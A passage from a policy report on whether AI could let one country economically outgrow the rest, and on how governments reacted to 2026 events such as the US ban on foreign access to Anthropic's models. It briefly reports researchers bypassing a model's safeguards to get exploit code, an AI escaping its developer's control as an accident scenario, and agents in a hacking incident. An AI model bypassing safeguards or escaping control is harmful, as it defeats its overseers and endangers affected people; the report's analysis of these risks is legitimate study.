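Trade complicates the argument because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind on its own.

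He thinks AI might take the United States that far. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 72 percent. The comparison is generous, since Britain took four centuries and started from a very small base. A group of allies would need a smaller increase, because by Davidson's figures the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce just over half of world output.

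But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out for itself what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson replies that a leading country whose economy was doubling every year might accept even a two-thirds fall in output for a short time, or might gradually reduce its reliance on other countries.

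Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that technology spreads. Countries that are behind can copy, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Selling a product abroad lets foreigners take it apart, and American companies would have a strong incentive to sell. An AI company could earn a great deal by teaching German workers to build robots in German factories, but the robots would then be in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He considers this most likely if the United States and its allies extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

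A leading group might also fear setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a group with a strong common ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent any part of it from breaking away.

Replies to Davidson's essay challenged it from both sides. Some readers thought he overrated copying as a way for other countries to catch up. They argued that if AI did research in one country at a hundred times the human pace, foreign engineers working at human pace would finish copying a product long after it was obsolete, and a lead of a few months could be decisive. Davidson answered that other countries would also have AI, either bought from the leader or slightly less advanced than the leader's, and could use it to copy faster.

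Another reply was that economic size does not give a country control over states with nuclear weapons. The American economy is already many times larger than Russia's or North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either. If this is right, middle powers without nuclear weapons have the most to fear from divergence. They have economic or military weight, but none of them can alone match the United States or China.

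### Three years without an event

Suppose AI raises one country's growth to 30 percent a year while the others continue at 3 percent. The leader's economy then grows by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year relative to theirs. The table shows how this compounds if the leader starts with a quarter of world output.

| Time since the start | Leader's size relative to the others (start = 1) | Leader's share of world output |
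|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.06 | 26% |
| 1 year | 1.26 | 30% |
| 3 years | 2.01 | 40% |
| 5 years | 3.20 | 52% |
| 10 years | 10.26 | 77% |

The leader gains about 6 percent on the others in a quarter and 26 percent in a year, and doubles its size relative to them in three years. Its average daily gain is 0.06 percent, which is too small for anyone to name the day on which the balance of power changed.

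Such a path makes it hard for a coalition to form, because it has neither the single large step in Morris and Yildiz's model nor a public event from which governments could learn how many others have noticed.

Trade would make the danger even harder to recognise. If the leader sold its AI abroad and the others' growth rose from 3 to 10 percent, they would get richer faster than almost any country in history. The leader would still double in size relative to them in just over four years. A government that opposed the leader would be asking its voters to give up that growth, so trade would also raise c, the loss from joining a coalition that fails.

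### The size of the effect so far

AI has not yet produced anything close to this example. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the data centre boom. He found that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because companies imported most of the equipment. The building and the accompanying rise in share prices had together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These estimates exclude any productivity gains, the signs of which Furman calls "debatable and not large".

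Other measures of the same boom sound more dramatic. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, says that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. For the same six months, Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 percent of GDP but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also find that the boom boosted demand very strongly but contributed less to GDP growth after they allow for imports.

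Much of the disagreement comes from what each figure counts. The 92 percent includes spending on imported chips and makes no adjustment for what the economy would have done otherwise, while Furman's 0.3 percent accounts for both. A foreign government could cite whichever figure supported its existing view.

Predictions vary even more. The Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates of how much AI will raise GDP, mostly over about ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates 0.9 to 1.6 percent and Goldman Sachs 7 percent, while a paper for the Bank for International Settlements gives 20 to 45 percent. Even 45 percent, spread over ten years, would add only about 3.8 percent a year. Only Robin Hanson's model has growth as fast as the leader's in the example. In that model, AI can do all human work and the economy grows by at least 45 percent a year. The council largely leaves that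 possibility out of its analysis.

The American government has nonetheless stated its ambition publicly. The council's title refers to the Great Divergence, when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and the council asks whether AI could cause a second one. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, repeats the comparison and describes the administration as preparing for "American AI dominance". Other governments have therefore been warned. But a government benefits from appearing to be winning, so its prediction is weak evidence that it is.

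### What outsiders can see

A country can't hide spending on the scale that AI requires. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites a study projecting that the AI buildout will require $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of about 3.6 percent of American GDP a year. That is a larger share of the economy than the railroad, highway and telecommunications booms took. But spending only shows what a country hopes to gain from AI, and its actual gains are much harder to measure.

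Economists would look for AI's economic effects in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. The Council of Economic Advisers calls it a lagging indicator, because companies need time to adapt to a new technology. Much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s.

Observers could easily disagree about what the current figures mean. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that American output per hour of work rose by roughly 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026. Total factor productivity rose by just 0.07 percent once the San Francisco Federal Reserve removed the effect of using existing workers and equipment more intensively. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues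 (2026) find that AI has had little effect on productivity so far and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent improvement mainly to causes that predate generative AI.

Experts also have good reason to distrust early signs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* quotes Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, as saying in March 2026 that forecasters are sceptical of periods of high productivity because they are rare and "often revised away". If forecasters waited for two years of figures before believing in a divergence like the one in the example, the leader would have gained 59 percent on the others by then.

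However, an economy growing by 30 percent a year expands by almost 7 percent in a single quarter, and no forecaster would put that down to measurement error. Late and uncertain statistics would mainly conceal a lead while it is still small, which may be when other countries could do most about it.

Governments might also disagree about which country is ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that private AI investment in 2024 was nearly twelve times as high in the United States as in China. But China received nearly 70 percent of AI patents in 2024–25, employs slightly more of the world's top AI researchers and generates twice as much electricity. The United States ranked only 24th in the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, far behind Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The country that develops the best models may therefore not be the one that gains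 the most from them.

Companies can conceal the most important evidence by keeping their best models to themselves. The public may also learn little from outside assessments. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that wants to stay ahead therefore has a reason to hide how far ahead it is.

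METR did publish its main conclusions, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz infers that AI might be able to improve itself without human help in less than a year. METR was more cautious about the evidence, much of which could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, even by people who could see it.

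In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version of the same report, the company called it plausible that the pace had already more than doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

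These findings concern one company's research, and a country's economy could respond much later or much less. But they show that an important acceleration can go on for months while outsiders have only a summary of it. Outsiders would have known even less if Anthropic had not given METR access.

### Four events that could reveal a lead

Even a slow divergence could produce a sudden event. The table scores four such events, and the divergence itself, on the five properties of a shock. The scores are judgements about typical cases.

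| Event | Sudden | Visible | Attributable | Violent | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual divergence | No | Partly, and late | To a country, but to no particular act | No | Increasingly |
| Capability demonstration | Yes | If public | Yes | No | Depends on how fast others copy it |
| Military use | Yes | Usually, though AI's role may not be | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal of access | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
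| Accident | Yes | If the damage spreads | Often unclear at first | Possibly | Possibly |

A company might shock governments by demonstrating that its AI can do something they had thought was years away. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but offered a preview only to selected organisations, because it feared that others would use the model for cyberattacks. After such an announcement, every government learns about the new capability on the same day. The announcement may also shorten the lead. Davidson points out that when OpenAI announced o1, even a published graph of its performance made similar systems much easier to build. A demonstration also breaks no rule, so governments have no obvious demand to make.

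**Military use.** *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes weapons that AI might make possible, including a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure and sensors that could locate submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Using the cyberweapon would be at least as shocking as an invasion. The sensors could upset the nuclear balance without anyone firing a shot, and rivals might not know they existed. Even after an open attack, observers might credit the victory to surprise or good generalship and overlook AI's part in it. A one-sided victory could also frighten other states into making terms with the winner, as the German breakthrough of 1940 may have done.

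**Refusal of access.** A government might forbid its companies to serve foreign customers, as in the access ban of June 2026. Such an order has a date and a known author, and every excluded country learns of it at once. It separates countries that have the technology from those that do not, and the excluded countries can jointly demand that the government withdraw it. Its main weakness as a shock is that the government can reverse it in a day, which gives the excluded countries a reason to wait.

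Refusal matters more than the other three events. If Davidson is right that a country can outgrow the rest only by blocking the spread of its technology, its government will probably have to forbid sales that its companies want to make. The divergence that would threaten other states most is therefore also the most likely to involve a public act against them.

The leader could still avoid a single dramatic ban by tightening export controls a little each year, or its companies could quietly keep their best models for their own use. It could also exempt friendly countries from its restrictions. The United States already leads a partnership on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, whose members range from Japan to Qatar. Exempting these countries would divide the states that might otherwise have formed a coalition.

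In an accident, an AI system might escape its developer's control and cause damage abroad. The harm would attract public attention in every affected country, but investigators might need weeks to establish who was responsible and whether anyone had intended it. Even for smaller incidents, outsiders need access to find out what happened. METR, for example, has investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the leading country might be among the victims, other governments would have reason to form a coalition with it against a dangerous technology instead of a coalition against it as a rival.

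### Would rivals act without waiting for an event?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the most powerful states would not wait for a rival to pull ahead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's head of AI. They write that if one state races towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, others "will not sit by quietly". The racing state could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may be able to dominate everyone else. In their view, rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would sabotage the project.

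The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly interfere with a model's training, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Burying a large data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime.

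Hendrycks and colleagues consider the most dangerous development to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times the human pace. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI progress would take one year.

They write that for deterrence to arise, states need only "collectively recognize their strategic situation", though each side's readiness to sabotage must also be common knowledge. To help with this, they recommend that governments allow inspections of data centres and make clear in advance how they would escalate. Their theory therefore depends on a shared understanding, which a shock can create but which can also arise without one.

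Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several critics in a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis also suspect that governments lack the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence services routinely spy on rivals' technology, and that analysts in both Washington and Beijing already understand the stakes.

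Timing is a more serious difficulty. Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier warning signs. Jason Ross Arnold objects that states cannot observe one another's AI projects well and that a sudden advance could catch them unprepared. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but say the danger comes with any race to superintelligence and is not a flaw in their proposal. That may be a fair defence of their policy, but it does little to support the prediction that rivals would recognise the threat in time.

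Other critics say that MAIM lacks a clear threshold that would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as the threshold and add that deterrence can work without precision. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no state has taken down the American power grid. But it may be hard to tell when the recursion has begun. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish it from research in which AI only assists, and METR's assessment suggests that companies move gradually from assisted research towards the recursion. If people with access to Anthropic's internal data found much of it ambiguous, a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell when the threshold had been crossed.

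Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, question whether threats of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threats would still be useful, because a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

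Even if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the great powers, a coalition would not necessarily form. One capable state can carry out sabotage alone and in secret, using intelligence that other governments never see. Middle powers would also be tempted to leave the work to others. If China disabled an American project, or the United States disabled a Chinese one, every state that feared the project would be safer, including those that had risked nothing.

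## How did governments respond when powerful AI was suddenly shown or withheld?

Governments faced three sudden AI events in 2026, and their reactions are small tests of whether such events bring states together. In April the American company Anthropic revealed a model it considered too dangerous to sell freely. In June the US government cut foreigners off from two newer Anthropic models. In early December Anthropic and its rival OpenAI announced that their AI had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The June order is the most useful test, because a country that tried to outgrow the others would probably have to deny them its technology.

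A government can respond to such an event by balancing or bandwagoning, or it can do something weaker, such as hedging or making a declaration. Hedging means staying on good terms with a powerful state while reducing dependence on it, in case it becomes unreliable. A declaration places no real burden on the government that makes it.

### The Mythos release in April

Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later wrote in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that this model, Mythos Preview, had been the first to beat the Institute's small, weakly defended test network.

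The model's skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. A company with access can find and repair flaws in its own software before somebody else exploits them, so it mattered whom Anthropic let in. By early June about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme initially admitted only American participants. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, recounts hearing foreign diplomats complain about this.

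The American government responded with an executive order on 2 June that let officials examine advanced models before release under a voluntary arrangement. Kerry says negotiations had cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's next model before its release.

The diplomats complained that their countries had been left out, and they wanted access. A government that wants access to a model has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the company that owns it and the state that regulates the company. This is closer to Schweller's bandwagoning for gain than to balancing, although the evidence here is a complaint rather than a policy.

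### What the order of 12 June did

Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few vetted organisations.

Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend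 access to Fable 5* (2026).

The US government had not done this before. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that earlier American export controls had mainly targeted chips and other hardware.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But if the company was right, the order kept an ordinary capability from allies while a Chinese company went on offering it.

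The order's legal basis was doubtful too. American rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses an AI model over the internet sees only its answers, not the numerical weights that make up the model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this is hard to call a release, though it concedes that the government might point to rivals who train their own models on the answers. Lutnick had also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet the order applied to Canadians and Britons as well. A company sued on 23 June, so foreign governments could hope that an American court would solve their problem.

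The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, but the second letter did not cover Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were more than 100 companies and federal agencies based in the United States. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and both models returned the next day. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

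Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. Neither Wingrove and Metz nor Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says that foreign governments played any part in the reversal. Meanwhile, at the administration's request, OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government approved.

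### The first week abroad

Other governments learned little new from the order, but it made the EU's dependence on foreign technology common knowledge. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80 percent of its technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing, according to official figures in Nolan (2026), *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted there, called this dependence "something that we have always known, but never really felt".

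**Canada.** On 14 June, two days after the order, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that relying too heavily on a few models had caused the problem and that countries should diversify. He also said that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Since he cleared Washington of blame, he was probably not trying to rally other countries against it.

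The French government did more than any other that week. On 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, would replace the American company Palantir's data tools with those of a French firm, ChapsVision. He said France should not "depend on the goodwill of certain partners" (Molle, 2026). He also pledged €655 million for AI up to 2030, according to ICT Business' *France Scraps AI Deal with Palantir in Sovereignty Push*.

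An intelligence agency that had used Palantir for about ten years could hardly have chosen a replacement in four days. The order probably gave Lecornu an occasion to announce a change officials were already considering, much as the EU had draft sanctions ready when MH17 was shot down.

The next day President Emmanuel Macron led talks among the G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes the United States, on giving "trusted partners" access to the best models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes him discussing options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. France was therefore hedging by reducing its reliance on one American supplier while asking for the products of another.

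**Germany.** Two German members of the European Parliament responded, though neither could commit the German government. Alexandra Geese took the hardest line, saying the order showed that Washington regarded Europe as an enemy. Sergey Lagodinsky took the most practical one. He wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

His proposal came closest to balancing, but the pool would be small. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so the pool would hold about a tenth of the total even if every other country contributed all it had. With that, those countries could keep useful models running during a cut-off, but they would struggle to match the leaders in training new ones.

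**Britain.** Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national security and defence. Al Carns, a member of Parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised British policy, saying it had put safety ahead of building a competitive industry.

**South Korea.** *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026), a survey of allied reactions for a South Korean outlet, lists complaints from France, Canada, Britain and Belgium but no action by Seoul. South Korea already belonged to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, which may have made it reluctant to protest.

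### Plans that were older than the order

Several projects that look like responses to the order began before it. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. Canada unveiled its own AI sovereignty plan the next day, according to PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). Delegates at a summit in New Delhi had already discussed a possible coalition of middle powers in February.

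Canada's ties with Europe are older still. The first meeting of the Canada–EU Digital Partnership Council, in December 2025, covered cooperation on AI research and the shortage of computing power (Government of Canada, *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership*, 2025). In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance for "trusted partners", building on a digital alliance from two months earlier (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

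The order could still have sped these plans up, and the EU package left room for that. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aimed to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The whole package was meant to attract €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not settled where the money would come from. Only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would have carried a strong requirement for European control. The economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble" and blamed American pressure.

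Kerry recalls an earlier scandal that suggests anger alone may not change much. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents on American surveillance, and Angela Merkel called for a European internet. The United States then added safeguards for foreigners, and Europe's highest court twice struck down the arrangements for sending personal data across the Atlantic. Yet the EU still buys most of its technology abroad.

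### From statements to agreements

The next table counts from 12 June.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | EU publishes its sovereignty package | −9 |
| 14 June | Carney calls for diversification | 2 |
| 16 June | France announces the replacement of Palantir | 4 |
| 17 June | G7 leaders discuss access for trusted partners | 5 |
| Late June | EU joins Pax Silica | Less than 19 |
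| 30 June | United States withdraws the order | 18 |
| 17 September | Carney proposes closer cooperation to the European Parliament | 97 |
| 23 September | UN Security Council meets on AI | 103 |
| 30 October | Canada and the EU launch their alliance | 140 |
| 9 November | Six governments sign the Paris declaration | 150 |

The EU's first major step after the order was to join Pax Silica, which brought it closer to the United States. Pax Silica aims to secure semiconductor supplies and counter Chinese AI development, and Kerry counted 24 governments backing its declaration. The EU thereby bandwagoned with the country that had just cut it off. From China's perspective, the same decision was balancing against China, so the label depends on which power the EU fears more.

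Officials had probably begun negotiating the EU's entry before 12 June, so the entry is weak evidence of how the order changed European policy. But it does suggest that the order did not alarm governments enough for them to postpone the entry.

In September, Carney asked the European Parliament for cooperation on AI, critical minerals and defence, according to Global News' *Read a transcript of Carney’s speech to the European Parliament* (2026). Six days later, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI. A meeting amounts to a declaration at most, and the Council could not act on AI as it did on Kuwait, because both of the countries likely to lead in AI hold vetoes.

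### What Canada and the EU agreed

The Canada–EU agreement of 30 October is the most substantial of these actions. Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026) launched an Alliance for the Future, which covers trade, energy, minerals, finance and defence as well as technology. Despite its name, the alliance does not commit either side to fight for the other.

The leaders promised "joint work" on the infrastructure and technologies behind AI, from "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure" to data, models and software. The wording shows where they want to be independent, but it does not commit either side to spending a particular sum or building a particular machine.

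Canada did get something definite when it joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, a network that includes 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories". Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on JUPITER, a powerful machine in Germany, according to *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026). Canada is also building its own public supercomputer under an $890 million programme, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, was open to connecting it to the network later. This is the kind of pooling Lagodinsky proposed, but on a scale suited to research.

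The two sides also planned first steps towards a new transatlantic data cable. About 80 percent of Canada's internet traffic now passes through the United States. At the same summit, Canada announced it would take a stake in Cohere, a Toronto AI company that is effectively taking over Germany's Aleph Alpha. Such measures would make a future cut-off less harmful, but Washington would face no greater consequences for imposing one.

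Much of the rest is unfinished. Carney wants Canada to become the EU's first "associate member", a status that does not yet exist. Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026) reports that the two sides have until their 2027 summit to define their "ever-closer association". Solomon then went to Berlin, where he discussed AI sovereignty, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026).

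The June order probably did not cause the agreement. The October meeting was the 21st summit between Canada and the EU, and most of its agenda did not concern AI. In announcing the alliance, Carney's office listed AI last among seven things a sovereign country needs secure access to, after critical minerals, semiconductors, payment systems, energy, vaccines and space-based communications (Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026)). Unexpected tariffs and President Trump's demand for Greenland had already given Canada and Europe reasons to work more closely together. The order may have made computing power a higher priority.

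### The Paris declaration

Ten days later, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration on AI safety (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). They agreed to develop a common framework for testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and support independent evaluation.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the first signatories, but the American, British, German and South Korean governments were not. The declaration was therefore aimed at dangerous technology, not at the country that makes most of it. If the signatories build the framework, they will know more about what the leading models can do, which could help them notice a widening lead. But a common test does not guarantee anyone access to those models.

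| Response | What it changed | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches in Canada, Britain and Germany, June | Nothing directly | Declaration |
| France's switch from Palantir | A contract and new AI spending | Hedging |
| G7 talks on trusted partners | A request for American models | Hedging, leaning towards bandwagoning |
| EU entry into Pax Silica | Closer supply-chain ties with Washington | Bandwagoning with the US, balancing against China |
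| Canada–EU alliance | Shared supercomputers, further talks | Hedging |
| Paris declaration | A plan for common tests | Declaration |

None of these responses was balancing against the United States. Balancing would have required several governments to take a joint step that noticeably affected it, such as withholding the European machines that American chip companies depend on or funding a rival model.

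### Why the June order is a weak test

The ban ended after eighteen days, before most governments could have organised a response. Coalitions can act faster than that, and those over Kuwait and Ukraine both imposed sanctions within four days. But the US government recruited members for both, and this time it had issued the order itself. Once Lutnick withdrew it, the excluded countries had nothing left to demand, though they had learned that he or a successor could impose another ban.

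The United States, which imposed the ban, was an ally of most of the countries affected. European governments needed American missiles for Ukraine and American protection for themselves, so the alliance dependence explanation from the Gulf War would have predicted a mild reaction. They could also believe, as Anthropic did, that the ban was a mistake. They would have inferred different intentions from a similar ban by China, or by an American government that had already left NATO.

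The harm was also slight. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, nobody had built much around it, and the models it replaced still worked. No one died and no army moved. In the joining game, the gain b from a successful coalition was therefore small, while its cost c included a quarrel with the main supplier of both weapons and AI. Governments that stayed out were probably acting sensibly, but they might act differently if a ban lasted for years and their economies already depended on the technology.

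By 5 December the order was only 176 days old, just short of the six months used here to define a fast coalition. Finland took 404 days to join NATO, so a slower coalition on AI is still possible. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Nolan, expects such controls to give Washington leverage in the short term and to encourage its allies to depend on it less in the longer term.

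### The cryptography warnings of December

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their unreleased models had made the discoveries during testing. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

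The companies had told the US government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency, which protects American government communications, urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the Americans. It confirmed that week that the weaknesses were real and affected algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies spoke publicly only after both governments had.

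The practical response was quick, but there was no aggressor to oppose and no need for a coalition. The companies brought forward their own switch to new encryption to the first half of 2027. Any government can do the same by adopting the new American standards, which the discoveries do not affect, and this protects it whether or not its neighbours follow.

The order in which people learned of the discovery may matter more to other states than the discovery itself. For a time, one government and two of its companies knew of flaws in codes that the whole world uses, and they still know details that others don't. A government could use such knowledge to read foreign messages, though nobody has accused Washington of doing so. Britain heard early because of its close intelligence ties with the United States. Other countries may conclude that friendship with the leader is the surest way to get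 a warning, which would give them an incentive to bandwagon. Countries without such ties can still replace their encryption, but they have to rely on those who know which algorithms are weak to tell them how urgent it is.

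## If an AI shock came, what else would a fast coalition need?

The AI events of 2026 hurt nobody badly enough to show how far governments would go in response. A worse shock might come, such as a ban on foreign users that lasted for years, or a one-sided military victory won with AI. Judging by the earlier cases, other states would respond quickly only if one of them organised the rest, officials had a response ready, there was money for reluctant members, few governments could veto the response, and the burden was bearable. Whether those conditions would hold depends mainly on which country had taken the lead in AI.

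| Condition | If China led | If the United States led |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | The United States, if it wanted the role | No state with comparable money, forces and ties |
| Earlier plans | Chip export controls, Pax Silica, American alliances in Asia | A few computing agreements, and drafts that no government has adopted |
| Money for reluctant members | American money, though China could offer better AI | The leader could pay states to stay out |
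| Vetoes | China's at the UN; each EU member's over sanctions | America's at the UN and in NATO; each EU member's over sanctions |
| Costs to members | Lost trade with China | Lost trade, American protection and access to AI |

### If China led

The United States could organise the other countries against China, as it organised coalitions in 1990 and 2022. It has already recruited allies against Chinese technology without an invasion to prompt them. In October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Quah (2026), in *US Economic Statecraft, Asian Economic Diplomacy*, describes how Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to align with these restrictions, so that their companies would not sell China what American companies no longer could. Reaching that agreement took about three months, but Japan's rules did not come into force until July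 2023 and the Dutch ones until September.

The agreement is some evidence against the view that fast coalitions need a shock, since the only sudden event was the American announcement. But the United States needed only two partners, and it had been pressing the Dutch over chipmaking machines since at least 2019. A coalition that also had to give up ordinary trade with China would need many more members, and they would have to make much larger sacrifices.

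China would also have something to offer them. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how a great power could make exclusive deals with middle powers, trading access to its AI for their resources or manufacturing capacity. If China had the best AI, the United States could still offer protection, money and access to its market, as it did in 1990, but China could offer better technology.

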